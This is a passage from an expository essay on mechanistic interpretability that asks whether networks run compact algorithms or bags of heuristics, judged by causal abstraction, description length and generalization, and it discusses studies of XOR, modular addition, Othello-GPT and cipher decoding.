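Causal abstraction is a stricter way to compare descriptions. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changing one of the algorithm's variables has the same effect as making the matching change inside the network. The test for a borrow in 226 − 68 was an informal example of this.

A standard test task has four inputs. One algorithm for it checks whether the first two are the same, checks whether the last two are the same, and answers yes if both checks give the same result. For A, A, B, C, the first check passes and the second fails, so the answer is no. If a researcher replaces the result of the first check with its result on D, E, F, F, where it fails, both checks have failed and the algorithm's answer changes to yes. If part of the network represents the first check, copying that part's activity on D, E, F, F into the network's run on A, A, B, C should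 also change the network's answer to yes. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps on which the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, examined whether tests like this single out one explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler operations. For example, "A or B, but not both" combines two general tests, while "A without B, or B without A" lists two cases. The team counted 56 such formulas that the network might implement.

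The network was small enough to search exhaustively, and the team found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly by themselves. On average, each circuit's neurons could be consistently interpreted as logical operations in 535.8 ways, for a total of 45,543 interpretations. The researchers also worked from algorithm to network, testing two candidate algorithms. They found 159 ways to locate these in the network with perfect interchange accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm. Agreeing to use neurons as the units would therefore not have settled which algorithm the network used.

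When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect ways to locate an algorithm rose from 8 to 3,700. Every trained network had more than one circuit interpretation, and preferring the simplest explanation still didn't leave only one.

The task may partly explain this. XOR has only four possible inputs apart from added noise, so there are few chances to rule out a wrong explanation. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logical operations at once, the number of explanations fell, though it stopped falling significantly after four operations. A larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. The team leaves open how far these results apply to language models.

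### When the map does the work

In the XOR study, the algorithm's variables had to correspond to neurons. Most recent work allows them to correspond to any directions in a layer's activity, and a researcher could also allow curved or tangled shapes. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly mild conditions, if the map between network and algorithm is unrestricted, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that performs it.

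The proof assumes that every input produces a different pattern of activity in each layer. Because the pattern identifies the input, a complicated enough map can compute from it whatever variable the algorithm needs. The map must also turn a changed variable back into activity that produces the required answer, so the proof assumes that every layer has some activity that leads to each possible answer. Finally, the network must have room for the algorithm's variables in the right order. Under these conditions, the map can perform the algorithm's computation, while the network mainly supplies a record of the input.

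Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps on Pythia language models with between 31 million and 410 million weights. A typical prompt was "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm chooses between the names using one internal variable, the order in which they appear. With flexible maps, interchange accuracy reached 100% even in untrained models with random weights.

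Maps restricted to directions gave more sensible results. The largest of these models began to learn the task around training step 3,000, and the restricted maps' interchange accuracy rose roughly along with its performance. An eight-layer flexible map had almost perfect accuracy from the start. But the flexible maps failed when the researchers trained them on one set of names and tested them on another, which suggests that they had partly memorized how to produce the right answers.

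Even with these results, some descriptions of a network are better than others. A simple map that works on new names is hard to dismiss. If a complicated map also works on a random network, its success is no evidence of an algorithm. But Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. They find it intuitive to prefer directions in this case but say they cannot justify the preference formally.

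### Are neurons the natural units?

The choice would be less arbitrary if the network's design favored certain units, and there is a good argument that it favors neurons. Each neuron separately applies a function such as ReLU to its own number. Suppose two neurons receive 1 and −1. ReLU turns these into 1 and 0. On axes turned by 45 degrees, the original pair becomes about 1.41 and 0. ReLU leaves these values unchanged, and turning the axes back gives 1 and −1 again. So a layer that applied its function along different axes would compute something else.

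Researchers call a set of directions with this special status a privileged basis. The argument applies to the neurons inside an MLP layer, but less clearly to the running list of numbers that the layers read and add to, where Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted their helix.

Neurons could have a special status and still be impossible to understand. For several years, many researchers thought so, because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. A famous neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that networks have more features to store than neurons, so they store unrelated features in overlapping combinations of neurons. If so, researchers would have to separate the features with a tool such as a sparse autoencoder before they could study them.

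In October 2026, Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread much of this evidence. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative sides of a neuron's activation) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job and another 7% have two related ones. Many apparent mixtures are extensions of one job. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" grew during training to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself". In an older image model whose last layer had seemed almost unreadable, changes to the architecture made at least 99% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret, with the same model size and training data.

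Cammarata warns that the 90% figure depends on how one treats weak activations and what one counts as "one thing". A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so a strict reader might count three jobs and a relaxed reader only one. The same problem arises when deciding whether a set of rules is related.

What a neuron appears to do also depends on whether researchers look at its inputs or its outputs. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that activates for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John. Its inputs look unrelated, but in both cases it promotes the word "John". Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that recalling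 a fact usually involves many neurons, most of them related to the fact. This is encouraging for researchers who want to interpret neurons, but it also resembles a bag of heuristics.

A description in terms of neurons may still be very long. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied a model that uses only some of its blocks for each token. A later blog post, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), reports that keeping only the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons in the chosen blocks raised the model's prediction error by just 2.9%. The post applied the same limit on error to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons needed rose about twentyfold.

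Even if neurons are the right place to start, labeling them one at a time can miss how they work together, as it would in the modular addition networks. A privileged basis therefore gives Nikankin and colleagues a stronger reason to study neurons than to conclude that the neurons' rules are unrelated.

### Which verdicts survive a change of units

The number of rules depends on the units the researcher picks. It can be two, four or twenty for the same layer, and an autoencoder's width may determine which. Whether the rules seem unrelated also depends on this choice, because neurons that look unrelated under one set of labels may belong to the same circle under another.

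Other findings about addition seem to depend less on the choice of units. In all three descriptions, the model combines rough size with more exact information about digits or remainders, and no carry passes from column to column. The descriptions also don't fit a model that looks up each answer in a full table, since the same neurons, waves or features help with many different sums. These conclusions are about what information the model uses and how widely it reuses its parts, so they don't require agreement on the parts' exact boundaries.

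Claims about the effects of a particular change can also hold whichever units the researcher picks. Suppose researchers move the activity for a sum one step around the circle of 10 and make the matching changes on the other circles. If the clock account is right, the answer should go up by 1 whatever the original sum was. If the model used a collection of unrelated rules, there would be no reason to expect the same shift every time. Someone who prefers neurons as units could describe the intervention as a change to several hundred activations, but the model would give the same answer. The result could show that the neurons act together on the sum, but not how the model calculated the sum.

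Such a test is convincing only if the map from the algorithm to the network is simple enough and works on sums the researchers didn't use to find it. Otherwise the map may contain the procedure they attribute to the model. A fair comparison between a short algorithm and a long list of rules therefore has to include the length of the map each one needs.

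## Can description length draw the line?

Description length can separate a compact algorithm from a long list of unrelated cases, but it gives a scale with no natural cutoff. Under this proposal, a mechanism is algorithmic if someone can describe it in far fewer bits than a list of its cases would take. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* contrasts many heuristic rules with "a crisp algorithm with a short description length". Description length is also much better at showing that a network has an algorithm than at showing that it lacks one.

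### Measuring a description in bits

The standard measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string s:

K(s) = min { length(p) : running p prints s }

*The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues, 2024) illustrates description length with two strings of N binary digits. If every digit is 1, the program "print 1, N times" is enough, and its length grows only as fast as the number of digits in N. A random string has no pattern, so the program has to contain the whole string and is about N bits long.

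Most data mix pattern and noise. The minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, deals with this by means of a two-part code. One part of the message states a model, and the other states whatever someone with the model would still need to recover the data:

total length = L(model) + L(data, given the model)

The best model has the smallest total length, counting both the model and its corrections. Making a model one bit longer is worthwhile if it saves more than one bit of corrections. A lookup table needs no corrections, but as DeMoss and colleagues point out, it is as long as the data it replaces, so it compresses nothing.

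### Three lengths

People who say that addition has a short description may mean different things. A table of the function for numbers up to 999 takes 11 million bits. The shortest program is far shorter, since column addition needs a 1,000-bit digit table and a few instructions. Neither figure depends on the network that does the adding. A faithful description of the network's mechanism could be much longer than the shortest program, because a network can compute a simple function in a complicated way.

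A network that adds by columns and one with a separate unit for each of the million pairs have the same input-output table and the same shortest program. Only a description of the mechanism distinguishes them, so its length is the one that matters here.

In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) apply the two-part code to explanations of networks. They add the length of the explanation to the length of the corrections needed to make it match the network. Because researchers have access to the whole network, they don't have to trade these two lengths against each other, as they would with noisy data. They can set a limit on the error and look for the simplest explanation that stays within it.

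The explanation has to match the network's intermediate steps as well as its outputs. Gauderis and colleagues call this explanatory faithfulness, to distinguish it from behavioral faithfulness, which only requires the same outputs. They also require that a reader could reconstruct what each part does from its explanation. Otherwise "a mathematical function" would be a correct, very short explanation of every part of every network.

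A complete account must also include the map that locates the algorithm in the network, so the length to compare with a list of rules is

L(algorithm) + L(map to the network) + L(corrections)

Some researchers also use description length to define a network's parts. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) defines a network's mechanisms as the set of components that minimizes the description length of its behavior per data point. The method splits the weights into components that sum to the original weights and are as simple as possible, with as few as possible needed for any one input. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) pursues the same aims with a different training method. Because the description length is averaged over inputs, it can be short even when the full list of components is long, provided the components are simple and each input uses only one or two of them.

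### A rule with exceptions

Real networks make mistakes, and the two-part code measures how much these add to the description. Suppose a network adds numbers up to 999 and gets 1% of the million sums wrong. We could describe its answers as "addition, with the following exceptions". Picking out one sum from a million takes about 20 bits, and stating the network's answer takes 11. The description therefore consists of the rule plus 310,000 bits for the 10,000 exceptions, and the exceptions take less than 3% as many bits as the full table.

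With more errors, the description is shorter if it marks every sum as regular or irregular with a one-bit flag and then states only the irregular answers.

| Sums the network gets wrong | Bits if each exception is named | Bits with a flag on every sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 310,000 | 1,110,000 |
| 5% | 1,550,000 | 1,550,000 |
| 20% | 6,200,000 | 3,200,000 |
| 50% | 15,500,000 | 6,500,000 |

Errors alone don't make a mechanism a bag of heuristics, because even a network that is wrong half the time has a description well below 11 million bits. If the errors follow a pattern, the description can be shorter still. The misprint in the column table's entry for 8 + 6 makes 20,505 sums wrong, and listing them as separate exceptions would take about 636,000 bits. Someone who knows the cause can describe the misprint instead in 12 bits, 8 to pick the entry and 4 to give the wrong digit.

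Llama3-8B gets 97% of additions of numbers up to 300 right. If that rate holds for all 90,601 sums, describing its answers as addition plus a list of exceptions takes roughly 73,000 bits, compared with 906,000 for a full table of answers. But this describes only the model's answers, so it would be equally short whether the model added digits in columns, placed numbers on circles or used thousands of rules of thumb.

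The rules of thumb are themselves a compressed description. A label like "result from 150 to 180" takes about 40 bits, enough to locate the neuron, name the type of rule and give two limits. Labels for the 3,200 important neurons would take about 128,000 bits, a seventh of the table. A faithful account would take more, since the labels leave out how strongly each neuron fires and how it affects the logits. Still, the estimate shows a problem with the standard "much shorter than a list of cases", because a bag of heuristics can meet it and still be many times longer than column addition.

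### Compression and real patterns

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) gives a philosophical argument for taking compression seriously. He wanted to know whether beliefs are real or just a convenient way of talking about brains, and he approached the question through pictures made of dots. Each picture has ten rows of ninety dots, with ten black dots alternating with ten white ones to form five black bars. Some copies have a few dots of the wrong color, and others have so many that the bars are hard or impossible to see.

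Sending a picture of 900 black or white dots takes 900 bits if every dot is listed. "Black and white bars, except for dots 57, 88 and so on" is a shorter description if there are few exceptions. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is more efficient than the dot-by-dot list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". Observers may still miss a real pattern. For example, if the dots were converted to a string of base-16 digits, most people couldn't tell that string from a random one.

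The criterion allows more than one real pattern in the same data. In Dennett's example, Jones and Brown bet on the next item in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and accepts many errors. Brown has noticed some order in what Jones treats as noise, and uses a more complicated pattern with fewer errors. Both make money. Brown may call his pattern more real, but Jones can answer that his own takes less work and lets him place more bets. Similarly, a short algorithm with many exceptions and a long set of heuristics with few could both meet the criterion in the same network.

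The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that the pattern we see in people's behavior must reflect a tidier pattern of structures in the brain, which noise partly hides. Dennett replied that many small processes could together approximate that tidier pattern even if the brain contained no such pattern. By the same reasoning, a neat pattern in Llama3-8B's answers could come from an untidy mechanism, so researchers have to apply the criterion to the model's activations and weights to learn about the mechanism.

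*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) builds on Dennett's criterion. It counts a pattern as real if a finite description both compresses the data and supports predictions that are clearly better than chance. On this account, a system understands a property of its subject if it has an internal model that captures such patterns and uses the model to predict that property reliably. Understanding comes in degrees: a system that only memorizes its training data has none, one with a compact model that works in a wide range of conditions has a lot, and most real systems are somewhere in between. Freeborn suspects that deep learning systems often have "fractured" understanding, spread over fragments that each work locally. This resembles a bag of heuristics, but he treats it as a point on a scale.

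### Most programs have no short algorithm

Seiller would call a network's mechanism an algorithm only if its description is much shorter than the program. He defines "much shorter" using a function f that grows more slowly than n, so that f(n)/n approaches zero. A program of size n has an f-succinct algorithm if it implements some algorithm of size at most f(n). If f is the square root, for instance, a program of a million symbols must implement an algorithm of at most a thousand symbols.

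He then shows that the share of programs of size n with such an algorithm tends to zero as n grows, because there are too few short descriptions. There are 2^n strings of n bits, but fewer than 2^(n−20) descriptions that are more than 20 bits shorter, so fewer than one string in a million can have a description that short.

The counting works only if a fixed procedure can turn the short algorithm back into the program. Otherwise, the diagram with a single arrow labeled "find the greatest common divisor" would be a succinct algorithm for every correct program, however chaotic.

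The theorem concerns all programs of a given size, and training doesn't pick one at random, so it doesn't follow that a trained network almost certainly has no short algorithm. Similarly, most pictures that people print aren't noise, even though almost every possible arrangement of 900 dots is. Seiller himself applies the result to generic settings of a network's parameters.

Training starts from random weights and leaves much of that noise in place, so an exact description of a trained network's weights is long even if the network runs a simple algorithm. DeMoss and colleagues remove the noise before measuring description length. They round the weights, replace the weight matrices with simpler approximations, and accept the result if the network's error on its training data changes by less than a set amount. Then they compress the result with an ordinary file-compression program. The files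 are 30 to 40 times smaller than with naive compression.

They tracked this measure in small transformers trained on arithmetic modulo 113. The compressed size rose while the networks memorized their training examples, then fell as they began to answer new ones correctly, a delayed improvement called grokking. Networks trained without a complexity penalty never improved on new examples, and their compressed size stayed high. *Grokking as Relational Abstraction Learning in Modular Arithmetic Transformers* (2026) also reports that complexity measures drop when such networks start to generalize.

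This is the best evidence that description length tracks a real change in mechanism. But the result depends on how the researchers compress the weights. The curve was almost flat when they used the raw weights, and the rise and fall disappeared in some of the networks when they used rounding alone. Nor can we tell from a small file which algorithm the network runs.

### One short rule for many local rules

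A long list can have a short description if one rule generates all its entries. For example, a one-sentence rule generates the 1,036 Othello patterns, even though the list looked like the opposite of an algorithm. Each pattern combines one of the 64 squares, one of eight directions, and a run of one to six opposing pieces that ends in one of the player's own. Of the 3,072 combinations, exactly 1,036 fit on the board.

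That sentence doesn't yet describe Othello-GPT, because many neurons detect groups of patterns and a faithful description would have to state which neuron detects which group. The rules for working out the board are a separate matter, and the Othello team analyzed too few of them in detail to tell whether they have a common source.

Computer scientists face a similar problem with circuits. A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so adding ten-digit numbers and adding eleven-digit numbers require different circuits. A method for numbers of any length is an infinite family of circuits, one for each length. If nothing connects the circuits in a family, the family can solve problems that no algorithm can. For example, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. A family of circuits can do this if we number the programs and let the circuit for length n contain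 the right answer for program n. No procedure could produce all of these circuits, even though each one is trivial.

To rule this out, computer scientists can require a circuit family to be uniform, meaning that a single Turing machine can generate the circuit for any size. The commenter who compared Othello-GPT's rules to a constant-depth adder suggested applying the same test to networks, so that a set of local rules may be one algorithm, run in parallel, if it has a short generating description. The adder passes because one sentence can specify all n(n + 1)/2 of its carry tests for n-digit numbers.

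The modular addition networks also roughly pass. A few frequencies, one formula and an even spread of phases describe most of the neurons. A more exact description would have to list each neuron's phase. Whether the description needs that list depends on how much error the researcher will accept.

But a short generating rule doesn't by itself distinguish an algorithm from a lookup table, because a table can have one too. "For every pair of numbers, build a unit that recognizes the pair and outputs its sum" is a short, complete description of a network with a million units. Such tables even form a uniform family. Complexity theorists usually exclude them by also limiting circuit size, for instance to a fixed power of n, which an exponentially growing table soon exceeds.

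A definition for networks would need a similar limit on the number of parts relative to the number of cases. The adder for ten-digit binary numbers has 55 carry tests for more than a million pairs. Description length alone doesn't separate a perfectly regular table from an algorithm. A table that a network learned from examples would probably be less regular, and so harder to describe briefly, but that would be a consequence of how it was learned.

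### What memorizing costs

Adding examples lengthens a list but leaves a general rule unchanged. If each memorized sum takes 31 bits and column addition takes 2,000 bits including its instructions, the list is shorter for up to 64 sums and the rule is shorter for 65 or more.

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, found a comparable crossover in networks that learn modular addition. They compared mechanisms by the size of their weights, which training often penalizes, and called a mechanism efficient if it can give the right answer a high logit with small weights. They expected memorizing to become less efficient as the training set grows, because nearly every new example requires a change, while a method that already handles the new examples needs none.

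To test this, they trained some networks on random answers, which a network can only memorize. They trained others on large sets of real sums and checked that more than 95% of the strength of the logits came from the trigonometric method. To reach the same logits, the memorizing networks needed larger weights when the training set was larger, while the weights the other networks needed did not depend on its size.

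The theory implies a critical number of examples at which both mechanisms are equally efficient. Varma and colleagues predicted that a network that had learned the general method would go back to memorizing if they continued training it on fewer examples than this. This happened, with a sharp drop in accuracy that hardly depended on how strongly training penalized large weights. They also trained 200 networks, each on slightly more examples than their estimate of the critical number. At least six ended up with accuracy clearly between failure and success, apparently because they combined both mechanisms.

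The size of the weights isn't a description length, though the two may often change together. DeMoss and colleagues point out that small weights can still hold a lot of fine detail. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that networks sometimes grok without a penalty on the weights, so their explanation is incomplete.

### Is there a turning point?

If a network that learns a general method no longer needs stored cases, one might expect a recognizable point at which it stops collecting patterns and starts running an algorithm. Two people debated this on an online forum while discussing Leela Chess Zero, a neural network that plays chess. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* reports that the network internally represents good future moves, and that in some positions these representations are crucial to its choice of move.

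A critic thought the network might only be recognizing patterns that span several moves, and tested it on chess problems with a single winning move. The network chose the right first move in slightly more than half of them, but it estimated its chance of winning at around 40% on problems it solved and 30% on those it missed. A player who had calculated the win would have been far more confident.

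The critic argued that pattern recognition improves by storing more knowledge, whereas a search algorithm needs less. A network that shifts from pattern recognition to search should therefore, at some point, begin to discard what it has stored. The critic believed that this happens when small networks grok, but not in Leela.

One of the researchers behind the look-ahead study didn't see why there should be a turning point. The researcher thought the natural scale runs from a literal lookup table to a search through every line of play with no heuristics, and that a system stores less as soon as it moves away from the table. Leela is far from both ends. The researcher agreed that most of Leela's parameters probably store knowledge and patterns, but had avoided claiming that it was on one side or the other, and had argued in the study only that it chooses moves in a way that has a particular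 structure.

DeMoss and colleagues found that the compressed size of a network can rise and then fall during training. This can happen even if the possible mechanisms form a smooth series. Varma and colleagues' explanation of the sudden change in small networks requires a gap in that series. In modular addition, the gap separates efficient general mechanisms from inefficient memorizing ones. They expect a language model to contain many mechanisms of widely varying efficiency. A turning point would then occur only on certain tasks, and its absence in Leela or Llama3-8B wouldn't show that they lack algorithms.

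### The choice of language

A description's length depends on the language in which someone writes it. In a programming language with a built-in "add" command, the program for addition is a single word. In one without numbers, it has to define digits and carrying first. For two general-purpose languages A and B, there is a constant c such that, for every string s,

|K_A(s) − K_B(s)| ≤ c

The constant is roughly the length of a program that translates between the languages. It doesn't depend on s, so it hardly matters for very long strings. A 5,000-bit translator is less than a thousandth the length of the full addition table for numbers up to 999, but it is five times the length of the digit table for column addition, and the complete table for XOR takes only four bits. On small tasks, the choice of language can therefore decide which of two mechanisms has the shorter description.

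Someone could abuse this freedom by inventing a language in which one symbol stands for all the rules in Llama3-8B. Dennett discusses a similar trick with his pictures, where sending the name "F" seems to take far fewer than 900 bits. A system that could name every possible picture would need names of up to 900 bits, so naming saves nothing overall. A fair comparison therefore has to fix the language before looking at the network, or count the definitions of any special symbols as part of the description's length. Even then, Gauderis and colleagues note that the complexity of an explanation depends on the goals, background and abilities of the person who receives it.

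### Why a short description is easier to confirm than to rule out

No general procedure can calculate Kolmogorov complexity. Compressing a file gives an upper limit, since the compressed file and the program that unpacks it together form a description. But there may be a shorter description that the compressor can't find. The output of a computer's random number generator, for example, looks patternless, but a short program produces all of it.

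This makes the evidence one-sided. Finding a short, faithful description of a network shows that it is algorithmic in this sense, but finding 3,200 labels only puts an upper bound on the length of the shortest description. The Othello team said they couldn't exclude a succinct algorithm alongside the rules. More careful work can reduce that uncertainty but generally can't remove it.

### Two memories of the same length

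Two mechanisms can differ in an important way even when their descriptions are about equally long. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues trained networks to memorize which points in a graph are connected (*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, 2026). In one of their graphs, many separate paths of equal length lead outward from a central point.

A network could store a graph's connections as a lookup table, with an arbitrary code for each point and a separate entry for each connection, or as a map that places points on the same path close together. The table's length depends mainly on the number of connections, and the map's length depends on the number of points and the coordinates needed to place each one. A graph made of separate paths from one center has exactly one more point than it has connections. For sparse graphs like this, Noroozizadeh and colleagues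 show that the table takes at most about twice as many bits as the map, and sometimes the same number. Comparing the size of the weights gives the same result.

The networks tended to learn the map anyway. On small graphs, a table could form in two training steps, while the map took about a hundred. The networks could also fit the table when the researchers froze the codes for the points, so they had enough capacity for it. The researchers partly explain the result for simple two-layer networks, but they leave open why larger ones tend to learn the map rather than the table.

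A table and a map of the graph give the same answers about which points are connected. They differ when the network is given the far end of a path and must find the first step toward it from the center. With a table, the network has to trace the path back one connection at a time, up to ten in these experiments, whereas with a map it can pick the neighbor of the center that lies closest to the far end. On graphs of up to 50,000 points, trained networks found the first step for paths they had never seen as a whole, in some cases every time.

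## Can generalization draw the line?

Generalization alone can't separate algorithms from heuristic ensembles, although it is often good evidence about how a network works. The proposal is that an algorithm keeps working on inputs that weren't in the training data, while a bag of heuristics fails on inputs outside its training range. The networks that memorized graphs seem to support this idea, since a table and a map of the same graph perform differently only on new paths.

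Success on new inputs can mean either interpolation or extrapolation, though. Nanda and colleagues trained their network on 30% of the pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. This was a test of interpolation, because the pairs were new but every number in them had appeared in training. Extrapolation is harder and means succeeding on inputs beyond anything in training, such as longer numbers. A bag of heuristics can interpolate, since a rule for results from 150 to 180 covers every pair with such a result, including pairs that weren't in training. The proposal therefore has to rest mainly on extrapolation.

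### A range with nothing outside it

Extrapolation can't be tested on some tasks. If a network adds every pair of numbers modulo 113 correctly, there are no other inputs to try. An extrapolation test therefore can't be applied to the clock, which some networks learn for this task, although it is one of the best-documented algorithms in any trained network.

Arithmetic in Llama3-8B is similar. The model reads whole numbers up to 1,000 as single tokens, so a mechanism that adds two such tokens has only about a million possible inputs. Longer numbers take up several tokens, which the model needs further machinery to combine, so a wrong sum may be the fault of that machinery. Within the million sums, a table of every sum would give the same answers as column addition, so no test of the answers could tell them apart.

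Column addition as taught at school also works on longer numbers. But a network that adds by column, with a separate copy of the digit table for each of three columns, has no fourth column, so it would fail on four-digit numbers just as the full table would.

### Bags and memories that generalize

Othello-GPT's top prediction is an illegal move only about 0.01% of the time. It can't have memorized the games, because the first ten moves alone can be played in more than 24 million ways. If the network tracks the board with a bag of heuristics, as the 2024 Othello team's best guess has it, then a bag of heuristics can generalize extremely well. A defender of the proposal could object that this is interpolation, because the test games came from the same random process as the training games. But a game of Othello has at most 60 moves, and a larger board would be a different task.

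A system can generalize without any rules. The nearest-neighbor method stores every training example and gives each new input the answer of the most similar stored one. Hahn and Chater (1998), in *Similarity and rules*, cite a theorem that, with unlimited examples and under mild assumptions, this method's error rate is less than twice the lowest that any method could achieve. The number of examples it needs grows exponentially with the number of irrelevant details in the input, which is a good practical reason to prefer a rule. But someone who saw only the accuracy of a nearest-neighbor system with enough examples might conclude that it used a rule.

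### A sound procedure that makes mistakes

Poor generalization is ambiguous too. A person who adds column by column, with a 1% chance of a slip in each column, will get about 90% of ten-digit sums right but only about 37% of hundred-digit sums, even though they follow the same correct procedure for both.

Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) looked for this kind of noisy procedure in GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B. Their paper, *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, is the shift-cipher study that came up in the debate over the "heuristics hypothesis". With a shift of 3, "FDW" decodes to "CAT". They encoded seven-letter strings, ranging from common words to nonsense, with all 25 possible shifts and asked the models to write out their decoding one letter at a time.

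They chose the task because it separates how common a problem is from how many steps it takes. A shift of 13 is by far the most common in online text, where people use it to hide spoilers, but decoding it requires moving each letter 13 places in either direction. A shift of 24 is much less common but requires moving each letter only two places forward. A model that relied on memory should do best at 13. A model that moved letters one place at a time, with a 1% chance of an error on each move, would decode 87% of the strings with a shift of 24 but only 40% with a shift of 13.

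GPT-4 showed signs of both memorization and reasoning. Its accuracy fell as the shift grew from 1 to 12 and recovered toward 25, but it jumped at 13. It also did much better when the right answer was a common word. Prabhakar and colleagues concluded that the models combined memorization with a noisy form of genuine reasoning, and were also influenced by how probable the answer was. GPT-4 was nearly perfect on an equivalent task that used numbers instead of letters, so its average of 32% on the letters doesn't show that it couldn't carry out the necessary steps.

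The mistakes were more informative than the scores. With shifts of 20 to 23, GPT-4 often moved a letter the right number of places in the wrong direction, a mistake we would expect from someone following a procedure. With a shift of 13, it made an error in the letters it wrote out but still gave the right final answer for 55 of 100 common words, compared with 34 of 100 for a shift of 4. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that when the shift was 13, the model had a second, memorized way to get from the code to the answer.

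In the online debate, the commenter reasoned that a pure bag of heuristics should do best on common problems, so the good results on short shifts were evidence of an algorithm. But the hypothesis's proposer suggested an alternative that would also make short shifts easier, in which the model chains a limited number of heuristics that each shift a letter by one place. The proposer also suggested settling the matter by looking inside the model for separate parts that turn a into b, b into c and so on, and for other parts that chain them. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so their scores are mainly of historical interest, but the ambiguity would remain with better models.

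### Short strings and long ones

The strongest case for the proposal comes from tasks whose inputs can grow without limit. The philosopher Saul Kripke imagined an operation called "quus", which matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. Someone who has practiced only with numbers below 57 has no evidence about which of the two operations they learned.

*How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (He and Wu, 2026) applies this puzzle to networks by comparing two ways of repeating a string backward. One system files each symbol under its position and looks up the position it needs. If its training strings had at most 40 symbols, it has never used position 41, and nothing in training determines what it will do there. The other system moves a counter up one step for each symbol it receives and down one step for each symbol it outputs. To choose each output, it looks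 up the symbol it recorded when the counter last had its present value. This lookup depends only on whether two counter values match, not on what the values are.

He and Wu prove that any system of the first kind has a "twin" that behaves identically on all the training inputs and differently on some longer one. They also prove that a system of the second kind that is right on every input up to a certain size is right on every input its memory can hold. When the string consists of 0s and 1s, the second system's rule covers only eight situations, which depend on whether the system is taking input or producing output, the symbol it receives and the symbol it finds. All eight come up in strings two symbols long. The rule is a lookup table with eight entries, and it works for strings of any length because the system keeps reusing it.

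The researchers built a machine with such counters and trained only the part that controls them. They compared it with transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network that processes a sequence one symbol at a time, on 15 tasks that included reversing strings and binary addition. They trained on inputs of up to 40 symbols. A run counted as fitting if it was at least 99% correct on new inputs of 31 to 40 symbols, and as extrapolating if its accuracy averaged at least 99% across lengths from 41 to 500.

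| System | Runs that fit | Runs that also extrapolated |
|---|---|---|
| He and Wu's machine | 30 | 27 |
| LSTMs | 19 | 12 |
| Transformers | 19 | 0 |

All 12 LSTM runs were on tasks that need only a fixed amount of memory. The results show that models that perform nearly perfectly on short inputs can behave very differently on long ones, so extrapolation tests are worth running. They don't show that transformers can never extrapolate, and He and Wu mention some that copied strings of up to 5,005 symbols after a change in how they represent position.

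Their machine also shows why a failure to extrapolate needs care. Each counter consists of cycles whose lengths share no common factor. With cycles of 3, 4 and 5 steps, it repeats after 60. On longer strings, the machine starts to confuse moments that are 60 steps apart, and the predicted accuracy for reversing n random bits with a counter that repeats after L steps is

(L + (n − L)/2) / n

That is 56% for 500 bits and a counter of 60. The researchers then gave the trained machine larger cycles, with no further training, and it reversed a string of a million symbols without a mistake. Whether a test at 500 symbols classifies the learned rule as an algorithm therefore depends on which memory the machine is given.

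Some runs learned the wrong rule. After training on binary sums of up to ten symbols, the machine had learned a kind of "quus", a rule that matched addition on the training sums but differed from it on longer ones. With training on sums of up to twenty symbols, the difference almost disappeared, and the machine got at least 99.2% of sums of two hundred-bit numbers exactly right.

No finite test can rule out a machine that matches the original on every input tried but fails on slightly longer ones. He and Wu get around this by examining what the machine's decisions depend on. In one experiment, they gave the controller a running count of its steps, then added a constant to that count on inputs of 31 to 40 symbols. In modular arithmetic, this changed between 33% and 55% of the answers, and accuracy at length 500 fell to between 29% and 67%. In reversal and two other tasks, it changed at most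 0.05% of the answers, and the machine remained exact at length 500. The effect of changing the count on short inputs thus predicted which runs would extrapolate.

### Mistakes within the familiar range

A bag of heuristics can also fail on ordinary inputs when its rules pull in different directions. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, gave seven open language models questions like "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" If r₁ and r₂ are the two numbers and s₁ and s₂ are the sizes of their units, the exact answer depends on

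margin = (log r₁ − log r₂) + (log s₁ − log s₂)

The first quantity is larger if the margin is positive. Here the margin is about −0.04, so the second quantity, 1.2 m, is larger. The models were accurate when the margin was large and much less accurate when it was near zero, even though those questions used the same range of numbers and the same units.

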